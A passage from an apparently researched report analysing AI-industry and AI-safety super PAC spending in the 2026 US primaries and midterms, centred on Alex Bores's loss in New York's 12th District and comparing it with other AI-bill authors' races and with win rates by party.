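Lasher might get to vote on a national moratorium. Frank Pallone, who stood to chair the House Energy and Commerce Committee under a Democratic majority, proposed one in June, according to *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC* (Weigel, 2026). Governor Hochul announced a moratorium for New York three weeks after the primary.

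Ball's argument makes sense if Leading the Future only wanted the better of two votes in Congress, but much less sense if it wanted to deter legislators from writing AI bills. Backing Bores would have shown them that they could write one and still get the industry's money. Bores would probably also have put more effort than Lasher into passing strict rules for AI models. And the group's support might have hurt Bores in a Democratic primary, which would have helped elect Lasher anyway.

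Ball, an incoming OpenAI executive, publicly questioned a campaign that OpenAI's president had helped pay for. He added that he hoped "the AI-optimist side of this gets its act together."

### Could candidates refuse AI money?

The backlash against AI money threatened both networks. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had urged politicians, "especially Dems," to pledge not to take the money, and predicted that it would "end up being toxic anyway," according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal* (2026). In July, Weigel described progressives trying to give the AI industry the reputation that AIPAC now has in Democratic primaries. They tell voters early which groups to expect attacks from, then point out who paid for the ads when they arrive.

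A pledge of this kind would do less than it seems to. Bores could have publicly asked super PACs to stop spending on his behalf, but he could not have made them stop. Lasher promised on his website to keep refusing corporate PAC money, but he still had help from Bloomberg's super PAC.

A pledge could cover direct donations, but some Democrats were looking for a compromise even on those. The Information reported that Sam Liccardo, a congressman from Silicon Valley, was trying to steer small amounts of tech money to other Democrats. He thought voters would mind small contributions less than the large ones billionaires make.

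If AI money became a political liability, supporters of regulation would have a lot to lose too. Bores's rivals had already attacked him over Larsen's money, and that kind of attack works the same way whatever the donors want from Congress.

### What Lasher promised

In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment," according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026). Rejecting both was easy because neither network had spent money to elect him, although one had attacked his closest rival.

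Voters can connect AI's effects on children, jobs and the environment to their own lives. Lasher did not mention catastrophic risk in that line, even though it is the subject of the RAISE Act, which he co-sponsored. If other Democrats copy him, they may talk about AI more often without addressing catastrophic risk.

Besides adding his name to the law, Lasher worked on a draft of it with Brad Hoylman-Sigal, then a state senator, according to Walsh's *In the Race to Succeed Nadler* (2026). Walsh described Lasher as a little annoyed by how much credit Bores got for his position on AI. She found the two men's plans for regulating AI similar, except that Lasher wanted a national moratorium on data center construction.

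But AI was less of a priority for Micah Lasher than for Bores. In April, the *Platform and Policies* page of Lasher's campaign covered twelve subjects, from foreign policy to hate crimes, but not AI. When Walsh asked Lasher what his first big issue in the House would be, he named housing, childcare and jobs.

So Lasher's pledge to pursue the same agenda probably means supporters of AI rules can count on his vote. They have less reason to expect him to write the bills, recruit cosponsors and spend months negotiating the details. If Congress has too few members willing to do that work, Bores's defeat set those supporters back, even though he and Lasher agreed on most of the policy.

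Lasher's allies attributed his victory to his experience rather than to AI. City Comptroller Mark Levine told the crowd that people had said "experience doesn't matter anymore in Democratic politics," and that the voters had proved them wrong. West Side Spirit similarly concluded that the district wanted known candidates it could rely on. Levine had endorsed Lasher and would naturally praise his experience, but that experience explains the result at least as well as any account centered on AI.

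### Verdicts from the press and strategists

The harshest verdict on Leading the Future came the day before the vote, when Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the group had tried to copy Fairshake and that its plan had already collapsed. After the vote, journalists and strategists drew very different conclusions from the same 4-point margin, largely because they emphasized different facts. The Verge's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) called the result a draw.

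| Source | Verdict | Fact that counts most |
|---|---|---|
| NOTUS | A disappointment for Public First | Bores lost after the network spent about $13 million on him |
| The Verge | A draw | Bores lost narrowly after the attacks had made him better known |
| The Information | A "Pyrrhic victory" for Leading the Future | The attacks turned a local race into national news about AI |
| Cooper Teboe, Democratic strategist | AI is now a "litmus test" for candidates | Voters fear that AI will replace them |
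| Axios | Challenging the industry isn't "politically toxic" | The winner had co-sponsored the RAISE Act |
| Rogelberg | AI companies are getting little for their money | Lasher promised the same AI agenda as Bores |

NOTUS used the simplest standard, which was whether the candidate Public First backed won. That standard is fair for a group that spends $13 million on one candidate, but it leaves out whether people elsewhere followed the race and what they learned from it.

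"Draw" describes the policy result fairly well, since either front-runner would have supported AI rules, but one side's candidate still lost. According to the full article, which hashmag.gr carried in Greek, Manhattan politics was probably the most important factor, since the city's political establishment backed Lasher. Bores still finished ahead of the better-known Schlossberg and Conway. If local politics decided the race, the result shows little about either network's power, and both may have wasted their money.

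Rogelberg's verdict allows for that possibility, but she also wrote that Lasher had been expected to win. The public polls in May didn't show this, and Walsh saw no clear front-runner in early June. If the loss was a surprise, it is somewhat better evidence that the attack ads worked.

Leo Schwartz of The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future. The group could easily afford the $8 million, but he thought its attacks had turned a sleepy race into national news and would probably make voters think more about AI in November. The fall surveys gave that prediction little support. Schwartz was more convincing when he said that billionaires trying to buy elections had become another reason for voters to dislike AI.

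Teboe told Schwartz that candidates for every office "from city council to president" would have to explain how they would keep AI from replacing voters "and their way of life." This is a question about jobs, which a candidate could answer well without supporting anything like the RAISE Act, and Teboe did not say which answer would win.

Piper thought Fairshake had succeeded because most voters weren't paying attention to crypto, whereas Americans were "beginning to care intensely" about AI. Kovacevich doubted that they were, and surveys so far support him. By Piper's own reasoning, Fairshake's methods might therefore still work on AI.

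Voters' distrust of the AI industry helps her case, because candidates can use it to answer the attack ads. But Bores's allies spent millions doing that and he still lost, so it is hard to defend calling the campaign against him a "spectacular failure."

Axios's main evidence was Lasher's record and Doug Fiefia's victory the same night. Fiefia is a Utah Republican who had defied the White House over an AI bill. Lasher's win is the weaker evidence because Leading the Future never attacked him.

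Politicians can fear taking a position even when it doesn't hurt them with voters. Weigel noted that by July Greg Casar, a House Democrat from Texas, was worried that other Democrats were too nervous about spending by AI super PACs.

All these verdicts were based on a very unusual race. According to the figures in hashmag.gr's translation, the two sides had spent $50.1 million in 19 states, more than half of it in New York's 12th District. The next largest amount, $4.6 million, went to seven Texas primaries, or about $660,000 each. A legislator considering how an AI bill might affect their next election would learn more from races of that size than from a $27 million race in Manhattan.

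## Other races run by authors of AI bills

At least three other state legislators who had written AI bills ran for higher office in 2026. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won seats in the US House, and Doug Fiefia of Utah won one in the state Senate. None of them seems to have faced an attack as large as the one on Bores.

| Candidate | AI bill | Race | AI money or other pressure | Result |
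|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York Democrat | RAISE Act, signed in 2025 | Open US House seat, safe for Democrats | About $8 million against him, $18 million for him | Lost the primary to Micah Lasher by 4 points |
| Scott Wiener, California Democrat | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, signed in 2025 | Open US House seat, safe for Democrats | At least $3 million for him | Beat Connie Chan, also a Democrat, in November |
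| Manny Rutinel, Colorado Democrat | 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems | Competitive US House seat held by a Republican | About $1 million for him by late June | Won the primary, then beat Gabe Evans |
| Doug Fiefia, Utah Republican | HB 286, a transparency bill | State Senate seat | White House pressure to drop the bill | Won the June primary and the November election |

### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

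If writing an AI bill were enough to make someone a target, Wiener should have been the first. Fortune traced AI companies' serious involvement in elections to SB 1047, his 2024 bill, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, the law that Hochul wanted New York to copy.

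Wiener and Bores announced their campaigns in the same week of October 2025, and Transformer expected the industry's super PACs to target both. In January, Transformer wrote in *The AI midterm races to watch* that Wiener was "despised" by many of Leading the Future's backers and that the group would probably oppose him eventually.

That attack does not seem to have happened. In late June, The Information reported that the two AI networks were not yet opposing each other in any race besides Bores's. In October, Wiener's opponent complained about AI money spent to help him.

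Leading the Future could have afforded to attack Scott Wiener. It ended June with $31.5 million after giving $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It may have held back because Wiener looked hard to beat. KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* reports that he led the polls throughout the race.

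His main rivals were also unlikely to be friendlier to the industry. Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, had suggested that Wiener would become beholden to Big Tech. Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, also wanted to rein in AI, though she and Wiener disagreed about how (Pho, 2026, *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*). But the lack of a friendlier alternative had not protected Bores, so Wiener's lead better explains why the group stayed out. Second thoughts about the New York campaign might explain its absence in the fall, but not its absence before California's primary on June 2, three weeks before Bores lost.

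Attacking a front-runner like Wiener would have been a better test of Leading the Future's power. In January, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket made Wiener the favorite in his primary at 44%, while Bores trailed Lasher by 31% to 47%. The New York odds cannot show that the group picked Bores because he was weak, since very little money was behind them and the group had chosen him two months earlier.

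Shortly before California's top-two primary, Mission Local described Wiener as the front-runner, with Chan and Chakrabarti close to even for second place. Chakrabarti had raised $5.18 million, Wiener $3.43 million, and Chan $389,000, according to CalMatters' *Direct Contributions to Candidates*. Wiener and Chan advanced, and Chakrabarti was eliminated despite having raised the most money.

Outside spending was small by the standards of Bores's race:

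- Families for an Affordable SF had spent more than $260,000 for Wiener by the end of March, according to Gazetteer SF. A 2024 rule change lets super PACs coordinate canvassing with campaigns, and this one did.
- Pro-Choice Majority Action, a group created in May that Mission Local linked to AIPAC's super PAC, spent $475,000 on ads for Chan that month.
- Abundant Future spent $136,000 against Chakrabarti.

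These counts stop at different dates, but together they come to less than $900,000, about a ninth of what Think Big spent attacking Bores.

The fall campaign was more expensive. Chan had Nancy Pelosi's endorsement and raised more than Wiener from July through September, but Wiener still led by $3 million in total fundraising, according to Gilman and Zhou (2026) in *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant*. In October, Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million into supporting him, which could have been more than Chan's whole campaign had, according to Zhou (2026) in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*.

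AI was a visible part of this race. The *More Information* page of Scott Wiener's campaign listed AI safety, affordability and standing up to Trump as the things he would make Congress deliver. Canvassers had to learn how to answer voters' questions about AI. *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate* (Zhou, 2026) reported that at an October debate, Wiener pointed to the AI laws he had passed, and Chan asked how independent he could be with millions of dollars of support from an AI-backed group.

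Chan's argument was much like the one Lasher and Schlossberg had used against Bores. Wiener won anyway, so help from AI safety donors does not always lead to defeat, though a front-runner can lose some votes over it and still win.

Wiener also embarrassed himself with AI. In August his campaign released a chatbot that posed as Chan to attack her record, then lost control of its responses. Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026) described the resulting argument over race, gender and the political risks of AI. Waldron's *‘Apologize and take it down’* (2026) reported that Wiener soon took the chatbot down.

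Chan conceded the day after the election. Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5% with about 57% of the votes counted (Lopez, 2026, *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi*). Chan expected the gap to narrow but no longer saw a way to win. Lopez's report of Wiener's victory statement mentions housing, health care and transit, but not AI. Both candidates wanted to regulate AI, so their race shows about as little as New York's about whether voters want AI rules.

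Wiener and Bores both ran in safe Democratic districts where the retiring representative endorsed an opponent, so how well voters already knew them is a better guide to why Wiener won and Bores lost. Wiener had been a city supervisor and then a state senator, had passed more than 100 state laws and was ahead from the start. Bores had been in the Assembly since 2023 and had to make himself known in a crowded field.

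California's election rules also helped Wiener. Under the same rules, Bores, who finished second in June, 4 points behind Lasher, would have faced him again in November. Both men could have competed for the roughly 26% of primary voters who had chosen someone else, as well as for independents and Republicans, though Bores might well have lost that election too.

### Manny Rutinel in Colorado

Rutinel was a lead sponsor of a 2024 Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. The law has little in common with the RAISE Act, which concerns catastrophes. His race is therefore some evidence of how voters treat legislators who sponsor AI rules in general, but weaker evidence of how they treat sponsors of AI safety laws.

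In late June The Information reported that Rutinel had "just $1 million" of support from AI super PACs but did not specify which network it came from. He won his primary the following week and faced Gabe Evans, a first-term Republican.

The race in Colorado's 8th District, which either party could have won, is probably the most relevant of the four for a legislator in a competitive district. Scripps News' *Democrat Manny Rutinel flips competitive Colorado 8th District* (2026) called it one of the most watched contests in the country. Doerfler's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026) described Rutinel's victory as "decisive."

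AI does not seem to have had much to do with Rutinel's win. The short profile in Associated Press' *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House* (2026) mentions his working-class background, his Yale law degree and his work as an economist for the Army Corps of Engineers, but not the AI law. Barton's *Colorado Dem Manny Rutinel Flip Flops on Meat and Oil* (2026), a hostile article that the conservative Washington Free Beacon ran on election night, concentrated on his past activism against the meat and oil industries. One article is thin evidence, but a critic looking for Rutinel's weak points apparently found his activism more useful than his AI law.

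Evans had won the seat by less than a point in 2024, so even a small national shift toward Democrats could have defeated him. Sponsoring an AI law did not stop Rutinel from winning in a good year for his party. The result does not show whether the sponsorship gained or lost him a few votes.

### Doug Fiefia in Utah

Fiefia faced opposition from a White House held by his own party. His bill, HB 286, proposed that developers of the most advanced AI models publish plans for protecting the public and children. KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol* reports that the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt testified for it at a hearing in January 2026. Axios reported that the White House pressed Fiefia to drop the bill, which became an early target of the administration's campaign against state AI laws. He refused, and in his Senate campaign he criticized the money that AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs" were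 spending on politics.

Fiefia won the Republican nomination for a Utah state Senate seat in the June 23 primary. Axios wrote that month that he had "won election" to the state Senate, but he did not win the seat until November 3. He takes office in January.

The difference, which would hardly matter for a Utah Republican in most years, mattered this year because the party's legislative candidates ran about 17 points behind their usual vote, with a nearly uniform shift across the state, according to *How the 'blue tsunami' swept through Utah's legislative map* (Schott, 2026). Even the state Senate's Republican majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, lost his seat, according to KSL's *Cullimore concedes Utah Senate race to Democrat*.

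Cullimore was also the chief sponsor of an AI law, a 2024 Utah measure that requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. He is not in the table because he was running for reelection, not higher office. Like Bores, he lost after sponsoring AI legislation, but his defeat is poor evidence of how such bills affect their sponsors' votes. The 17-point shift is several times larger than any plausible effect of an AI law on his vote, and it also affected Republicans who had never written one.

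A Republican may fear a hostile White House more than a super PAC, because many primary voters follow Trump's lead. Of the four cases, Fiefia's is the best evidence that a determined author can ignore a threat. He received a threat over a particular bill, kept the bill and won his primary. But Axios described pressure over the bill, not a campaign to defeat him, so it is unclear whether he would have survived one. He intends to keep working on AI policy, telling Axios that "the chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't."

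Another Utah state legislator, Karianne Lisonbee, had less success on the same day. She challenged Representative Blake Moore in a Republican primary and tried to make his position on Stratos, a huge proposed data center, a central issue. Moore, who won, did not oppose the project. He stressed the importance of data centers to national security and said local communities should have a say over water. Lisonbee's loss is weak evidence about the risks of writing AI rules, because she campaigned on a building project rather than an AI bill and faced a sitting congressman. But it does show that public anger about data centers, which polls found in both parties, may not be enough to remove an incumbent.

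### Writing a bill, being attacked and losing

Three of the four authors in the table won, so writing an AI bill was not generally followed by defeat, but four cases are too few to conclude much more. Even if they were a random sample of AI bill authors seeking higher office, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share who win would run from about 19% to 99%, which rules out little except that such authors nearly always lose.

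To measure the effect of authorship, a researcher would also have to compare these four with similar legislators who ran without having written an AI bill. Many of those legislators also lose, since only one candidate can win a primary, even when eight run.

Only one of the four candidates faced $8 million in AI-funded attack ads, and he was the only one who lost. This could be a coincidence. If exactly one of the four was going to lose for reasons unrelated to AI, and each was equally likely to be the one, there would be a 25% chance that the loser was the man Leading the Future attacked.

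Bores also received far more help from AI safety donors than the others did, so the table is equally consistent with the absurd theory that $18 million of support causes a candidate to lose. Because the support was largely a response to the attack, comparing him with Wiener, Rutinel or Fiefia cannot separate the effects of the two.

Both networks also chose their races selectively. In CNBC's July tally, as posted by Rep. Lieu's office, Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and only Bores had lost. As with Fairshake, some of that record may come from backing likely winners. Public First's $3 million in October for Wiener in San Francisco supported a candidate who had led throughout, and Leading the Future, the opposing network, did not oppose him.

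Party and district explain more of these results than AI does, though their effects differ by type of race. Rutinel benefited from a national shift toward Democrats, and Fiefia withstood it because his district was Republican enough. Bores lost and Wiener won against fellow Democrats, so party cannot explain the difference between them. Their records, their opponents and their states' election systems probably can. Axios found in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, and all four of these results can be explained without it.

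The comparison is more useful for estimating how often authors of AI bills are attacked. Leading the Future attacked one of these four, or 25%. In the earlier illustration, where an attack reduces an author's margin by 3 points, a 25% chance of being attacked would raise the risk of defeat by about 5 percentage points in an even race and by less than half a percentage point for an author with a 15-point lead. The chance of an attack is probably lower for less prominent authors.

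The table would not include legislators whom the threats had already scared off. And all four politicians wrote their bills before Bores lost, so their races cannot show whether his defeat deterred anyone.

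## How candidates backed by AI money fared nationwide

Few legislators who write an AI bill will face a campaign like the one against Bores, so the other races where AI money was spent are a better guide to what usually happens. Sataua reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. About $23 million of that went to Bores's primary, with $8.1 million spent against him and about $15 million for him, slightly more than the June counts.

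*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) counted just over $29 million from pro-industry groups by late October. If the two counts are comparable, groups that want stronger rules probably outspent pro-industry groups over the whole cycle, as they had by June.

Much of the money donors gave never went into a race, so a legislator who judged the threat by announced fundraising would have overestimated it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) put donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and politically active nonprofits at more than $180 million. Leading the Future alone had announced more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

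### From the March primaries to July

Texas, North Carolina and Illinois held the first primaries that drew large sums. In Texas, AI-linked super PACs supported at least seven candidates for Congress with more than $2.8 million in total, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Half of that came from Leading the Future, which spent $1.4 million in the state, according to Fox News. Transformer's tracker lists wins for the backed candidates in the 8th and 10th Districts and a runoff in the 19th.

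Each side backed a winner in North Carolina. Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout, who won a crowded Republican primary in the 1st District. Groups that Rouhandeh calls AI skeptics backed Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman who won in the 4th, with more than $1 million.

The AI industry did less well in Illinois. Leading the Future spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic House primary, but Jesse Jackson Jr., whom it also backed, lost his. The crypto network Fairshake spent $10.3 million trying to stop Juliana Stratton from winning the Democratic Senate nomination and $2.5 million against House candidate La Shawn Ford, but both won. Fortune (2026) described AI and crypto spending as a lightning rod in these races, although the industries' ads mostly promised to fight Trump and seldom mentioned technology.

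Ads elsewhere were no more informative. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams as someone who had "fought back against MAGA," while its Republican sister group promoted a "MAGA warrior" in Texas.

By July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and only Jackson had lost, a 96% success rate in decided races. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores, a 91% success rate. The two networks hold different positions on AI, so voters can hardly have been endorsing both.

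### Why win rates mislead

Fairshake's 2026 record shows how a group can have a high win rate without changing many results. A spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed winners in 86 of its 93 races, or about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) reported that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

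By her count, it won 84 of 92 races, or 91%. It would still have won 74, or 80%, if it had lost every competitive race, so its choice of races guaranteed a high win rate. In the races where money could plausibly have mattered, it won about half the time, and about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

Her sorting method relies on the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates how competitive each race is. Tech Influence Watch's *Elections* uses the ratings as of October 20 for the Senate and October 23 for the House. White's *Election results* counts a general-election race as competitive if Cook rated it "Toss-up" or "Lean." In races rated "Likely" or "Solid," money for the favorite counts as backing a likely or certain winner, and money for the other side counts as backing an underdog. A group achieves its goal when a candidate it supported wins or one it opposed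 loses.

Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat in a district rated "Solid," shows why the sorting is useful. The crypto and AI super PACs that White tracks spent $2.8 million supporting him, all but about $5,000 of it in the primary. His victory in November counts as a success for the groups, although he would have won that election anyway.

In the primaries for 88 of the seats White tracks, the crypto and AI groups achieved their goal in 80, or 91%. But only 72% of the $133.8 million they spent was on the winning side, because some of their failures were very expensive.

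Her method has limits. The ratings date from late October, when months of advertising may already have moved a race from one category to another. A win in a competitive race also does not show that the money caused it. And adding up "AI money" makes little sense where the two networks backed opposing candidates, since one AI-backed candidate had to win and the other had to lose. In Florida's 25th District, Think Big supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First's Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, supported his opponent, Scott Singer.

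### Competitive races in November

Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found from federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone into contested general-election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million across its network, enough for four more campaigns as large as the one against Bores, but most of what it spent that fall went to safe seats.

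Observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." That could be right, but there are more ordinary explanations. The parties' own committees spend hundreds of millions of dollars in a general election, so $34 million buys much less influence than in a primary. A network that wants allies in both parties also has little reason to help decide which one controls Congress.

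On the morning after the election, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But more than $64 million of the losing money was crypto spending on the Ohio Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) found, consistent with Fairshake's figures, that the industry won most of its races but lost its costliest one.

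The table below covers the nine races on White's list that drew AI money, plus two from Sataua's tally of close contests. It leaves out the crypto money. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks.

| Race | Spender | Position | Amount | Outcome for the spender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | American Mission, Building the Future | For Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost |
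| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For Mike Rogers (R) | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | For Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | For Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | $263,000 | Won |
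| Alabama 2nd | Public First | For Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | $960,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Public First | For Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future | For Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | For Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | Lost |
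| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | Against Buckhout | $612,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Public First | Against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |
| Colorado 8th | You Can Push Back | For Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | $977,000 | Won |

About 22% of this money was on the winning side in November. That figure slightly understates the success of the groups that spent in primaries, because Buckhout, Marques and Ricketts all won the nominations the money was meant to secure.

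The candidates' party predicts these results almost perfectly, while their backers' views on AI were only weakly related to who won. Nine of the ten Republicans backed by AI money lost, whether it came from Leading the Future, Public First or Alliance for a Better Future. Every group that supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican got the result it wanted. Public First did better than Leading the Future in this table largely because it spent $600,000 against a Republican in Colorado.

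In the close races Sataua tallied, most Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. Stan cites WIRED's estimate that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. Because it spent mostly in safe seats, its overall win rate could stay high even though it lost nearly all the close races it entered.

### The South Carolina Senate race

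Among competitive general-election races, the AI industry spent the most in South Carolina. Darline Graham, the Republican, had support from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future: American Mission and Building the Future, which promotes data centers. Sataua put their spending for her at $4.8 million, Rouhandeh at $4.5 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. The figures probably differ because they stop at different dates or cover different groups. Some of the money helped her win a primary runoff.

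Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

AI money probably did not lose Graham the seat by itself. It would have had to take more than 4.4 points off her margin, and campaign messages rarely have an effect that large in a general election. The industry's support may still have hurt her. Andrews clearly thought the nickname was worth using, and Rouhandeh pointed out that it might have done little damage two years earlier, when politicians were presenting data centers as economic development.

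Republicans also lost Senate races that year in conservative states where AI groups had spent little or nothing. In Kansas, AI groups spent $81,000 supporting Roger Marshall. In Texas, White's list shows $1.4 million of crypto spending and no AI money in the race Ken Paxton lost. Graham might have done slightly better without the nickname, or slightly worse without the ads, but it is impossible to tell which from her result.

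The race undercuts the idea that industry money protects the candidates who get it. Leading the Future can spend several million dollars on ads for an ally, but that spending also gives the opponent an issue to campaign on. For legislators deciding which side to please, the industry's support may therefore be worth less than its size suggests. The race is less reassuring for a bill's author facing attack ads, because Bores also campaigned constantly against the industry's spending and still lost.

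The South Carolina vote also wasn't about AI safety rules. The nickname referred to data centers, and a candidate could oppose every one proposed in the state without having any opinion on how OpenAI tests its models.

### Separating AI from the swing to Democrats

Democrats gained 41 House seats, eight Senate seats and five governorships, according to People's Policy Project's *How Do You Know Which Candidates Performed Well?* (2026). Bonica (2026), in *Parties Are Electable, Not Candidates*, compared the result to the post-Watergate Democratic wave of 1974. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, cited an estimate that the national climate was just over four points more Democratic than public polls had suggested.

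This affects the competitive category in White's method. If the polls in every state had missed by that much, a race they showed as tied would have ended with a Democratic win of about four points, close to the margin in South Carolina. Races that Cook rated as toss-ups would have tended to go to the Democrats together. If a group had backed ten Republicans in those races, its losses would have come from one misjudgment of the national mood rather than ten separate bad predictions.

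PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) provides figures for comparing AI money with money unrelated to AI. They cover general-election spending in races called by mid-November. The last two rows of this table come from the race list above and include some primary spending.

| Spender | Side | Amount | Share that backed winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLF PAC | Republican | $345.1 million | 3% |
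| CLF | Republican | $221.5 million | 4% |
| WinSenate | Democratic | $281.5 million | 100% |
| HMP | Democratic | $275.8 million | 91% |
| AI groups supporting Republicans | Republican | About $10 million | 3% |
| AI groups supporting Democrats or attacking Republicans | Democratic | About $2.4 million | 100% |

The AI groups did almost exactly as well as the main party committees on each side. Elon Musk's candidates did no better. Steinhorn (2026), in *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing*, reported that Musk put money into 21 races outside Texas and won one. If voters had been punishing Republicans specifically for AI groups' support, Republicans with that support should have done worse than other Republicans in close races. But a 3% win rate left hardly any room to do worse, so win-loss records cannot rule out a small backlash.

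Margins could show more. People's Policy Project explains that a candidate's raw vote share mostly reflects the district, so analysts have to compare it with the share that a typical candidate of the same party would have won there. A researcher could do this for the ten Republicans with AI support and see whether they fell short of other Republicans in similar seats, but ten races are too few to detect a small effect. If results vary around the expected margin with a standard deviation of 6 points, the average for ten races has a standard error of about 2 points (6 / √10). AI money would then have to lower these candidates' margins by about 4 points on average before the researcher could be reasonably confident that it had hurt them.

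Some journalists thought AI had more influence on the results. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argued that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win. It may have, especially where a candidate campaigned on it. But Bonica found that corruption in government topped the list of issues voters considered crucial, ahead of living costs. Voters' concern about corruption could include anger at AI companies' political spending, but it could also include many things in Washington unrelated to AI.

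### Data centers on the ballot

Voters had a more direct say on data centers than on any other AI subject. By Stan's count, they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on November 3. That result is far more lopsided than any poll about AI, and it shows that people acted on their opinions.

These votes, however, usually happen where a project is already unpopular, because opponents have to organize to get a measure onto the ballot. The 40 defeats show that data centers lose local votes in places like these, but a legislator can't infer from them what share of voters elsewhere feel as strongly.

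These voters also did not decide anything about the safety of AI models. Data centers burden nearby residents, while the RAISE Act concerns catastrophes. A company could comply fully with the RAISE Act and still build a data center in a town whose residents strongly oppose it. If the town blocked the data center, the company could train the same model somewhere else.

Politicians also treat data centers and AI regulation as separate subjects. Bores and Lasher both sponsored the RAISE Act, but only Lasher wanted a national halt to data center construction. As Steinhorn noted, Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has proposed a moratorium on data centers, a policy about whether and where to build them. Newsweek scored members of Congress on data centers from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), and Republicans averaged 3.64 while Democrats averaged 1.97. But majorities of both parties' voters want government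 to do more to regulate AI.

In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to data centers rose considerably between spring and summer, but demand for safety rules did not. This also suggests that anger over data centers was not turning into demand for safety rules.

A candidate who wrote a safety bill may still benefit from the mood behind these votes, because people who distrust AI companies over a data center are probably more willing to distrust their ads. But the candidate would have to make that connection for voters, and an opponent who also promised to block data centers could appeal to the same people without supporting the bill.

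### How the networks described their results

Public First's claim that November was "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation is partly right. Leading the Future lost its most expensive competitive race, and most of the Republicans it backed in close contests lost. But so did two of the three Republicans in the table whom Public First supported. Voters swung against Republicans generally, and that swing would have defeated many of them even if Leading the Future had never existed. Colorado supports Public First's claim better, because it opposed Evans there and he lost, though Democrats were gaining seats almost everywhere.

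In March, Leading the Future strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that "recent success across other primaries" had allowed the network to support more candidates who understood "the need for a national regulatory framework on AI." By the network's own standard of electing such candidates, a safe-seat winner is as useful as any other, because each has one vote in Congress. After November, the network could truthfully point to a long list of winners, but the list was not evidence that its money had elected them or that voters shared its view of state AI laws.

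In October, before the midterm results were in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given Leading the Future $25 million.

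## What lawmakers, companies and super PACs did afterwards

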